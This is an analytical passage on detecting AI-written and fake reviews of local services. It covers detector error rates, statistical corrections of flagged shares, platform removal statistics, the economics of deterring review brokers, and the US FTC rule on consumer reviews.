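The formula assumes that human texts get the same average score at every length. Of the three detectors that Janga and Zhan tested on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, this was true only of Binoculars. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts, Binoculars flagged 17% of those with 50 tokens and 29% of those with 10. The other two detectors wrongly flagged few short human texts but missed most of the short AI-written ones. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept false positives at about 5%. Binoculars then caught 22% of AI texts at 50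 tokens and 59% at 200.

None of these three detectors was trained on reviews, and such training helps a lot. For *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026), Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach had a language model summarise pre-2018 Google reviews of American businesses in a sentence or two each. They gave the summaries to six language models, with 50 prompts and 117 tones, and collected 78,724 AI-written reviews. They trained a detector on most of these reviews together with human ones, and tested it on the rest.

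They scored the detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that AI really wrote) and recall (the share of AI texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. In Meng's experiment, 51.2% of the reviews that participants called fake were AI-written, and participants caught 35.8% of the AI-written reviews, so their F1 was 42%. Schäfer and colleagues calculate one F1 for AI texts and another for human texts and average the two. Their detector's scores were:

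| Test texts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Google reviews, same six models | 99.98% |
| Google reviews of 100–300 words, three new models | 99.94% |
| Google reviews of 20–100 words, three new models | 99.37% |
| Health app reviews of 20–100 words, three new models | 99.59% |
| Film reviews from another dataset | 40.58% |
| News from another dataset | 35.55% |
| Reddit posts from another dataset | 30.39% |

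The detector did well on AI texts generated from the researchers' own 50 prompts, even when the models were new to it or the reviews were short. It did badly on AI texts that other people had generated. It may therefore have learned patterns specific to those prompts, as the researchers acknowledge.

Much of the drop also seems to come from old models. The detector caught every film review by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but very few by GPT-2, which no review broker would use today. Its false positives are more worrying, because its score on human film reviews implies that it wrongly flagged about 12% of them. (The reported score is 46.8%, but a batch with no AI texts can score only about 50% once the detector makes a single mistake.)

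These results are compatible with Meng's because the detector had seen tens of thousands of labelled examples from the same prompts, while Meng's participants and chatbots got none. Most of its reviews were also several times longer than Meng's. Google could train a detector on its own reviews, but it wouldn't know which prompts a broker had used, and Tung, the Singapore broker, deliberately added flaws.

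### What two detection firms have reported

The best-known figures for local services come from The Transparency Company's *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews* (2024). The firm, which sells review fraud detection, ran its software on 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and judged nearly 14% of them likely fake. According to the Associated Press, the firm had a "high degree of confidence" that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million of the reviews.

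The firm has a commercial interest in high figures. GatherUp's *Counting the true cost of unmanaged fake reviews* mentions that the firm now belongs to GatherUp, a review management company. Greg Sterling, one of the report's authors, co-founded Near Media, and Near Media's *Review Fraud & Its Economic Impact* discloses that the firm sponsored the podcast on which its founder discussed the findings. These interests are a good reason to check the figures, though they don't make them wrong.

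The 14% comes from proprietary software that combines 170 signals. The announcement gives no error rates, so an outsider can't tell how many honest reviews the software wrongly flagged.

The 2.3 million AI-written reviews are about 3.2% of the 73 million. Even if all of them were fake, they would be only 23% of the roughly 10 million likely fakes, so by the firm's count people wrote at least three quarters of the likely fakes.

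The firm also says that AI-written reviews have grown by 80% a month since June 2023, which can't be right as a steady rate. If 2.3 million reviews had accumulated at that rate over the 18 months to November 2024, only about 47 would have been written in June 2023, but the Associated Press reports that the firm saw AI-written reviews "in large numbers" by the middle of that year. About a million would have been written in November 2024, and more than a billion in November 2025. By comparison, Yelp received about 22 million reviews of every kind in all of 2025.

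In *Fake AI Reviews Are Ruining Google. What Can We Do?* (Ellis, 2025), Curtis Boyd, the firm's founder, said that AI-assisted reviews could outnumber human ones by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. At a growth rate of 80% a month, this would have happened within months, but no published count shows that it has happened yet.

The $300 billion estimate is harder to check because the announcement doesn't explain the calculation. The firm's figure of $2,385 lost per household is not independent support, since it is the same estimate divided by about 126 million, roughly the number of American households.

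A total far smaller than $300 billion seems more likely. If fake reviews mislead 14% of customers and each of them loses a quarter of what they spend, all customers together would have to spend about $8.6 trillion a year on services they chose by their reviews to lose that much. That is more than a quarter of the American economy. The firm may have used larger losses per customer, and its report does discuss unnecessary surgery. But a homeowner who hires a worse plumber because of fake reviews loses only the difference between that plumber's work and what a better one would have done for the same money.

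Originality.ai, which sells a text detector, has published studies of two home services. In Lambert's *12.7% of Plumber Reviews are Likely AI in 2025*, the firm's director of marketing and sales reports on 1,611 Google reviews of 100 Canadian plumbers in ten cities. The companion study, *Over 1 in 5 House Cleaning Reviews are Likely AI in 2025*, covers more than 700 reviews of 100 American cleaning firms. The detector flagged these shares as likely AI:

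| Year | Canadian plumbers | American house cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6% | under 4% |
| 2021 | 2.9% | under 4% |
| 2022 | 3.3% | under 4% |
| 2023 | 8.1% | 9% |
| 2024 | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| 2025 | 12.7% | 21.3% |

Both studies excluded reviews under 100 words, which make up most reviews. In Meng's sample, only one Amazon review in ten had more than 60 words. Language models tend to write at length, so a sample of long reviews probably contains a higher share of AI text than a typical profile does. If one plumber review in ten had 100 words or more, and AI had written none of the shorter ones, the 12.7% would correspond to about 1.3% of all plumber reviews.

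The samples are also small. If the plumber reviews were spread evenly over the six years, about 270 would date from 2025, and chance alone could move that year's figure by about four percentage points either way. The upward trend is much more convincing than any single year's figure.

### Correcting a share for the detector's mistakes

The detector flagged 2.6% of plumber reviews in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Lambert describes these reviews as AI-generated, but nearly all must have been false positives.

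Write *p* for the true share of AI-written reviews, TPR for the share of them that the detector catches (its true positive rate, the same thing as recall) and FPR for its false positive rate. The detector flags some reviews correctly and some wrongly, so the share it reports is

*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published the epidemiological version of this correction in 1978. The false positive rate can be estimated from texts that people wrote before language models were common. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates it for scientific papers using papers from 2020 to 2022.

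For the Canadian plumbers, the flagged shares for 2020 to 2022 average about 3%, which is a fair estimate of the false positive rate. Suppose that the detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews. The true share for 2025 is then

(12.7 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 11.1%

The correction is small here, but it depends on two rates that nobody has measured for plumber reviews in 2025. Other values give quite different answers from the same 12.7%:

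| False positive rate | Detector catches 100% | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| 3% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| 6% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 12.4% |

A corrected total also doesn't show which reviews are AI-written. With a 3% false positive rate and a true share of 11.1%, about a fifth of the flagged reviews are human-written. If the true share were 1%, about three quarters would be human-written.

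The formula becomes unreliable when a detector flags human and AI texts at nearly the same rate. Meng's participants had a TPR of 35.8% and an FPR of 34.2%, so the denominator is 1.6 percentage points. A one-point error in the share of reviews they call fake would move the estimate by more than 60 points. We therefore can't count AI reviews by asking people how many they think they have seen.

False positive rates also vary between writers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers, but only 11.6% after AI had polished the essays. Newer detectors are much better, but this variation is still a good reason to distrust comparisons between cities. Lambert reports the highest flagged share in Quebec City, at over 12%, and the lowest in Hamilton, at just under 2%. Quebec City is mostly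 French-speaking, and Lambert gives no separate error rate for French, so the gap may partly reflect language.

The Transparency Company's 14% estimate is harder to correct because it covers fake reviews, and there was never a period without them that could show how often the software wrongly flags honest reviews. If the software caught 80% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of honest reviews, the true share would be 12%. If it wrongly flagged 10%, the true share would be under 6%.

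### Independent estimates

Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products. On Yelp, the share flagged as AI-written rose from about 1.5% before ChatGPT to a peak of 3.5% in early 2023, then fell to around 2.3% by July. On Amazon, it doubled from about 3% to 6%. If the false positive rate equals the share flagged before ChatGPT, and the detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews, the true shares in mid-2023 would be about 0.9% on Yelp and 3.4% on Amazon.

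The same correction gives 5.9% for plumbers in 2023, several times the Yelp figure. The studies used different detectors, and Knight and colleagues included much shorter reviews. Yelp also forbids AI-written text and filters reviews heavily, while the plumber reviews came from Google.

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports a later count by Pangram, another seller of detection software. Pangram's detector flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews from the first pages of 500 best-selling products. This rate is close to the corrected 2023 figure, although the products and the detector were different.

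No independent study seems to have counted AI-written reviews of plumbers, locksmiths, movers or cleaners. The best recent measurement covers web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human writing, and allowed the error rates to vary with language, text length, type of site and time. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was highest, at 27.5%, among the sites with the fewest important links to them, which include many small businesses' sites and probably most plumbers' sites. But the business or its marketing agency writes the text on those sites, so the figure is weak evidence about reviews.

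Lerman and colleagues studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without using detectors, comparing the week before each OpenAI price cut or model release with the week after. Trustpilot labels a review as verified if it has confirmed a transaction or experience, which should make verified reviews harder to fake. If AI were helping people write fake reviews, unverified reviews should change more.

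Ratings changed only slightly. Compared with verified reviews, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. New models had more effect than price cuts, and firms with the fewest or the most reviews were the most affected. The researchers think firms probably used AI to attack competitors.

Their explanation is plausible, but an unverified reviewer may be an angry customer who finds it easier to write a complaint with a better chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that Trustpilot may also have removed more of the fake praise than of the fake complaints. Changes in the length of reviews or in their similarity to each other might have been more direct evidence of AI use, but the researchers found no significant change in either. They say their method can't estimate how many AI-written reviews Trustpilot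 carries because it measures only the immediate response to each event.

### AI-written and fake are different things

A perfect text detector would still not show how many reviews are fake. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 plumber reviews are fake and that AI wrote 111 of the 1,000, in line with the corrected estimate of 11.1%. Two very different markets fit these numbers:

| | AI-written fakes | Human-written fakes | AI-written genuine reviews | Share of AI-written reviews that are fake |
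|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI users are cheats | 100 | 0 | 11 | 90% |
| Most AI users are customers | 20 | 80 | 91 | 18% |

Deleting every AI-written review in the first market would remove all the fakes, along with reviews from 11 honest customers. In the second market, it would remove reviews from 91 honest customers and leave 80 fakes.

Some AI-written reviews come from real customers. The Associated Press reports that some non-native English speakers use AI to get the language of their reviews right, and that Amazon and Trustpilot allow AI help if the experience is genuine. Spero found that 93% of the AI-written reviews in his sample carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. He treats this as a sign that the badge is no longer reliable, but reviews by honest buyers who used a chatbot would also carry it, as would reviews by people whom Amazon sellers recruit to buy a product and praise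 it. Spero told the Associated Press that many AI-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people posting often enough to earn the site's "Elite" badge.

Most reviews have five stars, including 71.5% of those in Lerman's Trustpilot data, so a high share of five-star ratings among flagged reviews can only suggest abuse if it exceeds the share among unflagged ones. Originality.ai treats the ratings as a sign of abuse because 73.3% of the flagged plumber reviews and 95.4% of the flagged cleaning reviews had five stars, but its plumber study doesn't give the ratings of the reviews it judged human. Knight and colleagues found similar ratings among flagged and unflagged reviews. Spero found five stars on 74% of AI-written reviews and 59% of human ones, which could mean more fake praise or simply that satisfied customers are more willing to let a chatbot write for them.

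Readers seem to care mainly about whether the experience was real. Knight and colleagues found that people rated the same review as less useful and persuasive when it was labelled as AI-written. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that the review was based on a verified in-person experience.

Many fake reviews contain no AI text. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* studies real Amazon customers recruited to buy products and review them. Its method used only public data to find 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom the researchers had identified separately, and it suggests that about one in eight verified reviews in the 2023 data is suspect. Meng and colleagues report that a study for the UK government concluded that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake. That study looked at features such as a reviewer's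 posting history and the similarity between reviews. Neither estimate covers home services, but both rely on patterns of behaviour, which can reveal a fake review whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Desai and colleagues asked their models to judge separately who wrote a text and who came up with its ideas. This helps to identify reviews in which a customer supplied the facts and a chatbot wrote them up. On the 860-document sample, Fable 5.2 correctly credited a human with the ideas in 99% of cases where a human supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text. But these judgments don't show whether a review is genuine, since a plumber could invent a boiler repair and write the review himself.

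## What does detection cost, and when does it deter?

A language model can vary the wording of a fake review, but it can't change which account posted it, when, or what else that account has reviewed. Platforms therefore rely heavily on account behaviour to find fakes, and the computing for this is cheap. The larger burdens are the staff time spent checking doubtful cases and the loss of genuine reviews that platforms delete by mistake.

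### Signals that do not depend on wording

In 2025, Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews for suspected AI writing, about 8% of the roughly six million it hid or removed. Its software uses hundreds of signals, many of them about users' activity on the site.

An account's history is the simplest of these signals, and it exposed the account that Kay Dean found reviewing businesses on two continents. Timing helps too, since a plumber who does ten jobs a week can't earn 30 reviews in a day. Platforms can also see which internet connection (IP address) a review came from, and often which device. In 2025 Yelp put warnings on 363 business pages where it found many suspicious positive reviews from one IP address or from users who may belong to a group that trades reviews.

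People who work for the same broker tend to review the same clients, so a platform can look for that overlap. Suppose a city has 100 plumbers, 100 movers and 100 locksmiths, and customers choose evenly among them. If two people have each hired a plumber, a mover and a locksmith, the chance that they picked the same three firms is one in a million. But 100,000 such customers form about five billion pairs, so around 5,000 pairs would match by chance. Ten accounts that all reviewed the same three firms would be far stronger evidence than two. Real customers favour popular firms and take their neighbours' advice, so innocent matches are more common than in this example.

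Honest customers of local services can easily look suspicious. Households seldom hire a plumber, so many genuine reviewers have almost no review history. A plumber who hands each customer a tablet produces a string of five-star reviews from one device. A plumber who emails last year's customers may get eight reviews in a weekend.

Yelp staff also infiltrate online groups that trade reviews, and in 2025 they identified more than 1,100 suspicious groups, posts or individuals. Yelp made over 1,020 reports to other platforms, such as Facebook and Craigslist, and 60% of those reports led to action. This method can catch brokers who advertise openly, however well the reviews are written.

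### How one system follows the links

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, describe a system that the Chinese online shop JD.com uses to judge suspicious reviews. It starts with one review and works outwards:

1. It finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days. The similarity score is λ × (closeness in meaning) + (1 − λ) × (overlap in words), with λ set to 0.5. The comparison covers photographs as well as text.
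2. It looks up the accounts, devices and IP addresses behind all these reviews, and then other reviews that came from the same sources at around the same time.
3. It joins everything into a graph, a map of which reviews resemble each other, which account posted each one and which device each account used.
4. A language model reads this evidence, looks for signs of collusion and gives a risk score with its reasons. The system acts automatically on high-risk reviews and passes medium-risk ones to staff.

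The researchers built a dataset of 300,000 reviews and tested JARVIS on a part they had set aside. JARVIS had a precision of 98.8% and caught 90.1% of the fakes, compared with 95.3% and 83.0% for JD.com's existing system. In a live trial, JARVIS caught 27% more fakes and cut the time staff spent on each check by 75%. JD.com receives more than 1.5 million new reviews a day, so it runs the full process only when review statistics look abnormal or staff ask for a check.

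The researchers also found that removing accounts, devices and IP addresses from the graph hurt the results more than removing related reviews. This is encouraging for detecting AI-written fakes, because varied wording makes similar reviews harder to find but leaves the account and device behind each review traceable.

People outside a review platform don't have its device records. *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector, FraudSquad, that needs only the account, product, rating, date and text of each review. It links reviews from the same account, as well as reviews of the same product that have the same star rating or appeared in the same month. It then combines these links with a numerical summary of each text.

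Researchers tested FraudSquad, a fake-review detector, by having three language models each write about 2,500 five-star reviews for poorly rated Amazon products. They planted each batch among 86,758 real reviews and trained FraudSquad on one graphics processor, using labels for only 1% of the reviews. It caught 96 to 99% of the fakes, and 89 to 92% of its flags were correct. At most about 93% could have been correct, because the researchers flagged 3% of reviews when only 2.8% were fake.

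FraudSquad did much worse on real Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels. Only 34% of the reviews it flagged had been filtered by Yelp, compared with 13% for random flagging, and it found 38% of the filtered reviews. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so this test measures agreement with Yelp rather than accuracy in detecting fakes. But the Amazon test was probably too easy, since every planted fake appeared within five days of the product's first genuine review, whereas Tung, the Singapore broker, posted his fake reviews at intervals.

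Lu and colleagues also tested other methods on JD.com's data, where FraudSquad had 69% precision and 60% recall. A network method published in 2022 by He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two co-authors had 80% precision and 82% recall. Detectors evidently become much less accurate when applied to a different platform, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on reviews of plumbers or locksmiths.

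### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Even a detector that keeps its error rates on a new platform can become much less reliable there. Write *b* for the share of reviews that are fake, *s* for the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* for its false positive rate. The share of its flags that are correct is

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Take a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine reviews, and run it on 10,000 reviews:

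| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine reviews flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 180 | 83% |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 196 | 48% |

When fakes are rarer, the detector catches fewer of them and wrongly flags more honest reviews. If 2% of reviews were fake, its false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to under 0.4% for 83% of the reviews it flags to be fake.

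The same problem makes it hard to apply the JARVIS results to other sites, because Lu and colleagues don't give the share of fakes in their test set. If half of the test reviews were fake, the results imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%, and about 63% of JARVIS's flags would be correct on a site where 2% of reviews were fake. If only a tenth of the test reviews were fake, about 94% of its flags on that site would be correct.

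Platforms can make their flags more accurate by checking only where something already looks wrong, as JD.com does. If 30% of the reviews on suspicious profiles are fake, 95% of the flags that the detector in the table raises there are correct. But this approach misses cheats who never cause an abnormal pattern, such as a plumber who needs only 14 fake reviews and could post one a week.

Google publishes a different measure, accuracy, in the reports on content moderation that European Union law requires of large platforms. Its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) puts the accuracy of automated decisions on Maps at 88% for the first half of 2025, based on human evaluation of a random sample of contributions that included photographs and facts about places as well as reviews. Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system catches violations when most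 contributions are honest, because a system that let everything through would be 90% accurate if 10% of contributions broke the rules.

### What a mistaken deletion costs a small firm

If a plumber with ten genuine reviews and a 4.5 average loses one five-star review, the average falls to 4.44, which hardly matters. Losing five lowers it to 4.0, while a firm with 200 reviews and the same average would still have 4.49 after the same loss. If one star is worth 5 to 9% of revenue, as Luca found for restaurants, losing half a star costs a firm that takes in $300,000 a year between $7,500 and $13,500 a year while the rating stays down. A plumber who gets three new reviews a month would need nearly two months to replace the five.

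If a detector with a 2% false positive rate made its mistakes independently, a plumber with ten genuine reviews would have an 18% chance of losing at least one and practically no chance of losing five. But detectors that use behavioural signals tend to flag reviews in groups. If five customers reviewed the firm on the same tablet or in the same weekend, the detector may well flag all five.

Several companies that monitor Google profiles reported a surge in deletions in 2025. GMBapi's *The Global Wave of Deleted Google Reviews* (2025) is based on tens of thousands of business locations. At the July peak, nearly 1,200 of them, or 2%, lost at least one review in one week, more than six times as many as in January. Most of the deleted reviews in home services had five stars. Localo (2026) recorded 5,500 deletions in the last quarter of 2023 and 154,000 in the last quarter of 2025. In its latest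 data, 89.1% of the deleted reviews had five stars.

These figures show that reviews disappeared, but not how many of them were genuine. GMBapi blames overreach by Google's AI, but it sells a tool that tracks deleted reviews. A crackdown on purchased praise would produce the same pattern, and most reviews have five stars anyway. Localo's count would also grow if it monitored more profiles. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Deleting Local Reviews More Than Ever* (2025), some reviews disappeared because of a fault that Google had just fixed when GMBapi's findings came out.

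Google's European figures give better evidence of mistakes. Between January and June 2025, Google acted on 43.3 million contributions to Maps on its own initiative and received 2.2 million complaints about Maps decisions. It reversed 1.3 million decisions and upheld 0.8 million, so more than 60% of the complaints it decided succeeded. The reversals equal about 3% of its actions. The true error rate could be higher than 3%, since many people don't complain, but it is probably below 60%, since those who do complain probably have stronger cases than average. The figures cover photographs and other contributions as well as reviews.

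Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. These bodies decided 58 cases about Maps on their merits in that period and overturned Google's decision completely in 46. Google reports that it implemented none of the decisions that went against it.

Plumbers have a further difficulty when a review is deleted, because the person who appeals is usually the one who posted it. A firm may therefore have to ask a customer to contest the deletion of a review they have probably forgotten. Google's *Appeal Maps user-generated content policy enforcement actions* says that the company sometimes makes mistakes but allows appeals only for certain types of violation.

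The worst reported losses came in the summer of 2026. One business owner reported a drop from about 4,651 reviews, collected over many years, to 63 within a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Reviews Go Missing For Many Businesses* (2026). Many owners said fake reviews had flooded their listings shortly before the genuine ones disappeared, and in some cases the reviews disappeared after the owner reported the fakes. Google said it sometimes pauses reviews on a profile to prevent abuse, and promised to restore any it had removed wrongly. It later said all the missing reviews should be visible again.

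The episode suggests a cheap way to attack a competitor. Someone who posts obvious fakes on a rival's profile, whether praise or complaints, might get the rival's genuine reviews hidden for a while. A platform that punishes businesses for the fakes on their pages needs to know who paid for them, and it usually doesn't know.

### When fraud stops paying

By the earlier formula, each surviving fake costs *c* / (1 − *d*), where *c* is now the whole price of a posted review and *d* is still the share that the platform removes. At the Singapore price of S$5 a post, a plumber who needs 14 survivors to go from 3.8 to 4.5 stars would face these costs:

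| Share removed | Cost per surviving review | Reviews to post for 14 survivors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | S$5 | 14 | S$70 |
| 50% | S$10 | 28 | S$140 |
| 90% | S$50 | 140 | S$700 |
| 95% | S$100 | 280 | S$1,400 |

The cost of a surviving review rises slowly at first and then steeply as the removal rate increases. Going from no removal to 50% adds S$5, while going from 90% to 95% adds S$50.

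Even S$1,400 is well below what the plumber might gain. At the low end of the earlier estimate, 0.7 stars would bring in an extra US$10,500 a year. If 30% of that were profit, the gain would be US$3,150, or about S$4,100. For removal alone to make the fraud unprofitable, the platform would have to remove more than 98% of the fakes, so that the plumber had to post over 800 to keep 14. If the gain were a tenth as large, the platform would still have to remove about 83%.

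Penalties change the calculation much more. Let *m* be the number of surviving reviews the cheat needs, *V* the gain, *q* the chance of punishment and *F* what the punishment costs. Fraud stops paying when

*mc* / (1 − *d*) + *qF* > *V*

American law allows civil penalties of up to about US$50,000 (about S$65,000) for knowing violators, as Trustpilot's chief executive notes in Fortune (2024). If the platform removes half of the fakes, cheating becomes unprofitable on average for the plumber once the chance of paying that penalty reaches roughly 6%. If the platform removes 90%, that threshold falls only to about 5%. A modest risk of a large fine therefore deters more than a big improvement in filtering, at least when the authorities can find the firm and it has the money to pay.

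The actual risk of detection is hard to estimate but appears low. In 2025, Yelp issued 363 warnings about suspicious reviews and 128 about businesses whose reviewers had been offered payment, a total of 491 worldwide. If 10,000 businesses had bought reviews on Yelp that year, each would have had about a 5% chance of a warning, which drives away customers but is not a fine. Tripadvisor (2025) warned around 9,000 businesses about offering incentives for reviews in 2024, but a private warning costs a business very little.

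Public warnings do little against invented firms like those in the Hu case, and a fine is useless if nobody can find the owner. Removal matters more against such firms, especially if it is quick. The formula treats a review as either removed at once or permanent, but a review that is removed after six weeks can bring in calls before then. GMBapi found that a large share of the deleted home-services reviews disappeared within six months of posting, but that may still be long enough to repay a S$5 investment many times over.

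Platforms can also raise the cost of each posted review by closing the accounts behind it. Samantaray reports that in 2025 Google restricted more than 782,000 accounts on Maps and blocked or removed over 292 million reviews, or about 370 reviews for every restricted account. This ratio is rough because some accounts may post thousands of reviews and Google can suspend accounts in other ways, but it suggests that many accounts stay open after several rejections. If a broker pays S$10 for an account and posts 370 reviews from it, the account adds about three cents to the cost of each review. If Google closed the account after five reviews, it would add S$2 to each.

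Closing linked accounts would hurt brokers most. If a broker uses the same 50 accounts for 100 clients, one exposed account can lead the platform to the other 49 and to every client. The broker can avoid this by keeping each client's accounts and devices separate, but then has to pay for many more accounts and devices.

### What the platform gains from catching fakes

A company could probably afford to have people look at every rejected review. If moderators paid $20 an hour spent one minute on each of the 292 million reviews Google rejected, the work would cost about $97 million a year. At ten minutes each, it would cost nearly $1 billion. But a moderator who spent ten minutes reading "Great job, fixed our boiler" still could not tell whether the repair happened. Checking that would take a message to the customer, a reply and perhaps an invoice, and open review sites were designed to work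 without that evidence.

When a platform misses a fake, most of the harm falls on the homeowner who hires a bad plumber and the honest plumber who loses the job, and neither may ever learn why. People whose reviews disappear do complain. In the first half of 2025, Google received 2,162,365 complaints in the European Union about actions it had taken on Maps and only 5,689 about its refusal to remove something. The second number includes only people who had already asked for a removal, so it leaves out a great many who were misled without knowing it.

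These pressures favour leniency, but platforms also have reasons to be strict. Readers may abandon a site they distrust, and the public warnings that Watson and colleagues studied improved consumers' opinion of the platform. Platforms have most to gain from visible action against obvious fakes, and less from expensive investigations of plausible ones.

Platforms' income from the businesses under review complicates this further. The review site Trustpilot sells subscriptions to the businesses that people review there. In March 2026 the Italian Competition Authority fined it €4 million. According to the authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026), the company had not adequately checked that reviews were authentic, including some that it labelled as verified, and had not told consumers enough about the paid services that businesses used.

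The authority objected in particular to Trustpilot's tools for collecting reviews. Trustpilot promoted them as a protection against false reviews, but they let businesses choose which customers to invite. A plumber who invites only customers who seemed pleased can get an excellent rating without any fake reviews, so a fraud detector would find nothing wrong.

Trustpilot (2026) strongly disagreed with the finding, defended its fraud checks and said it would appeal. Reuters' *Italy fines review platform Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading consumers; shares slip* (2026) also reports a more serious accusation, made some months earlier by the short seller Grizzly Research. Grizzly accused Trustpilot of creating fake profiles that gave companies negative reviews and then pressing those companies to subscribe. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Grizzly had a reason to make damaging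 claims, and the Italian authority's announcement contains no such finding.

### What removal figures measure

Four of the largest review sites publish how many reviews they remove:

| Platform | Latest figure | Share of reviews submitted | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Over 292 million blocked or removed in 2025 | Up to 23% | Over 240 million in 2024 |
| Yelp | About 2.4 million removed by staff or through account closures in 2025 | 11% | 3% of submissions in 2024 |
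| Trustpilot | 7.8 million removed in 2025 | 7% in 2024 | 4.5 million in 2024 |
| Tripadvisor | 2.7 million judged fraudulent in 2024 | Nearly 9% | Less than half as many in 2022 |

The Google figures come from Samantaray and Leader, and the 2024 Yelp figure comes from Yelp. The 2025 total comes from Trustpilot. The earlier total comes from TechInformed, which also reports that software removed 90% of those reviews automatically. Trustpilot reports 61 million submissions that year. The comparison with 2022 comes from NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*.

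The definitions differ so much that ranking the platforms would be a mistake. Google counts every review that breaks its rules, including obscene ones. Yelp's removals rose from 3% to 11% of submissions in a year when it closed more than 889,800 fake accounts connected with airline phone-support scams, and closing an account deletes its reviews. Much of the increase may therefore be unrelated to reviews of local services.

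Some of the reviews that platforms remove describe real experiences. Tripadvisor deleted 360,000 reviews linked to schemes in which businesses rewarded staff for positive reviews, and some of those probably came from actual guests whom staff had pressed for a review. Google received 930,825 defamation notices about Maps content in the European Union in the first half of 2025 and took down 919,363 items as illegal. GMBapi reports that 13% of all one-star reviews have disappeared from the German businesses whose reputations it helps to manage, and it describes German law firms that offer volume discounts for removing bad reviews. Some of the removed reviews were surely false, but a business can also use the process to suppress honest complaints. Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* explains that business profiles there now show roughly how many reviews were removed because of defamation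 complaints in the past year.

Even a platform that removed only fakes would not reveal how many remain. Suppose it removes 80 of every 1,000 reviews, and all 80 are fake. What its readers see depends on the share of fakes it catches:

| Share of fakes caught | Fakes submitted | Fakes still visible | Share of visible reviews that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89 | 9 | 1% |
| 50% | 160 | 80 | 9% |
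| 20% | 400 | 320 | 35% |

A rise in removals is just as ambiguous. Trustpilot says that fake reviews are increasing and that it is using more sophisticated technology to find them. Either could explain the jump from 4.5 million to 7.8 million. A Tripadvisor vice president told CNBC that the company's detection had improved, which accounts for at least part of the increase since 2022.

Google already publishes a better measure for YouTube. It samples views at random, has people check the videos, and estimates the share of views that went to videos that broke the rules. In the second quarter of 2025, the figure was 0.14 to 0.15%. The same method would be less reliable for Maps, because the text of a review seldom shows whether the job took place.

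A platform could instead measure its filter by planting its own fake reviews. It would hire brokers to post, say, 200 reviews on profiles set up for the test, without telling its moderation staff, and count how many survived after a month. Its estimate of the survival rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Which?, a British consumer group, did something similar on a small scale when it used review brokers to get fake reviews onto Google for a business it had invented. Google had told it that automated systems scan every review before publication. When Which? tried again the following year, it could still add a fake business and get fake reviews published.

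## What does US law forbid, and how has it been enforced?

A plumber who writes or buys fake reviews breaks federal law, but the platform that publishes them usually doesn't. For years the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and so covers fake reviews. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has also had more trouble getting customers their money back.

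The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since October 21, 2024, largely closed both gaps for reviews. A business that breaks it can face a federal lawsuit, refunds to customers and civil penalties, which the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) puts at up to $53,088 per violation.

### What the rule forbids

| Section | What it forbids | What the offender must have known |
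|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | Writing, creating or selling a fake review | Nothing stated |
| 465.2(b) | Buying a fake review of one's own business | Knew or should have known it was fake |
| 465.2(c) | Getting a fake review from staff, agents or their close relatives for another site | Knew or should have known it was fake |
| 465.4 | Paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative | Nothing stated |
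| 465.5 | Reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection | Nothing stated for a manager's own review. For reviews that a manager requests from staff or relatives, the manager must have discouraged disclosure, failed to ask for it, or ignored a missing disclosure they should have noticed |
| 465.6 | Passing off a review site that the business controls as independent | Nothing stated |
| 465.7(a) | Using groundless legal threats, intimidation or false public accusations against reviewers | For accusations, knew they were false or was reckless about it |
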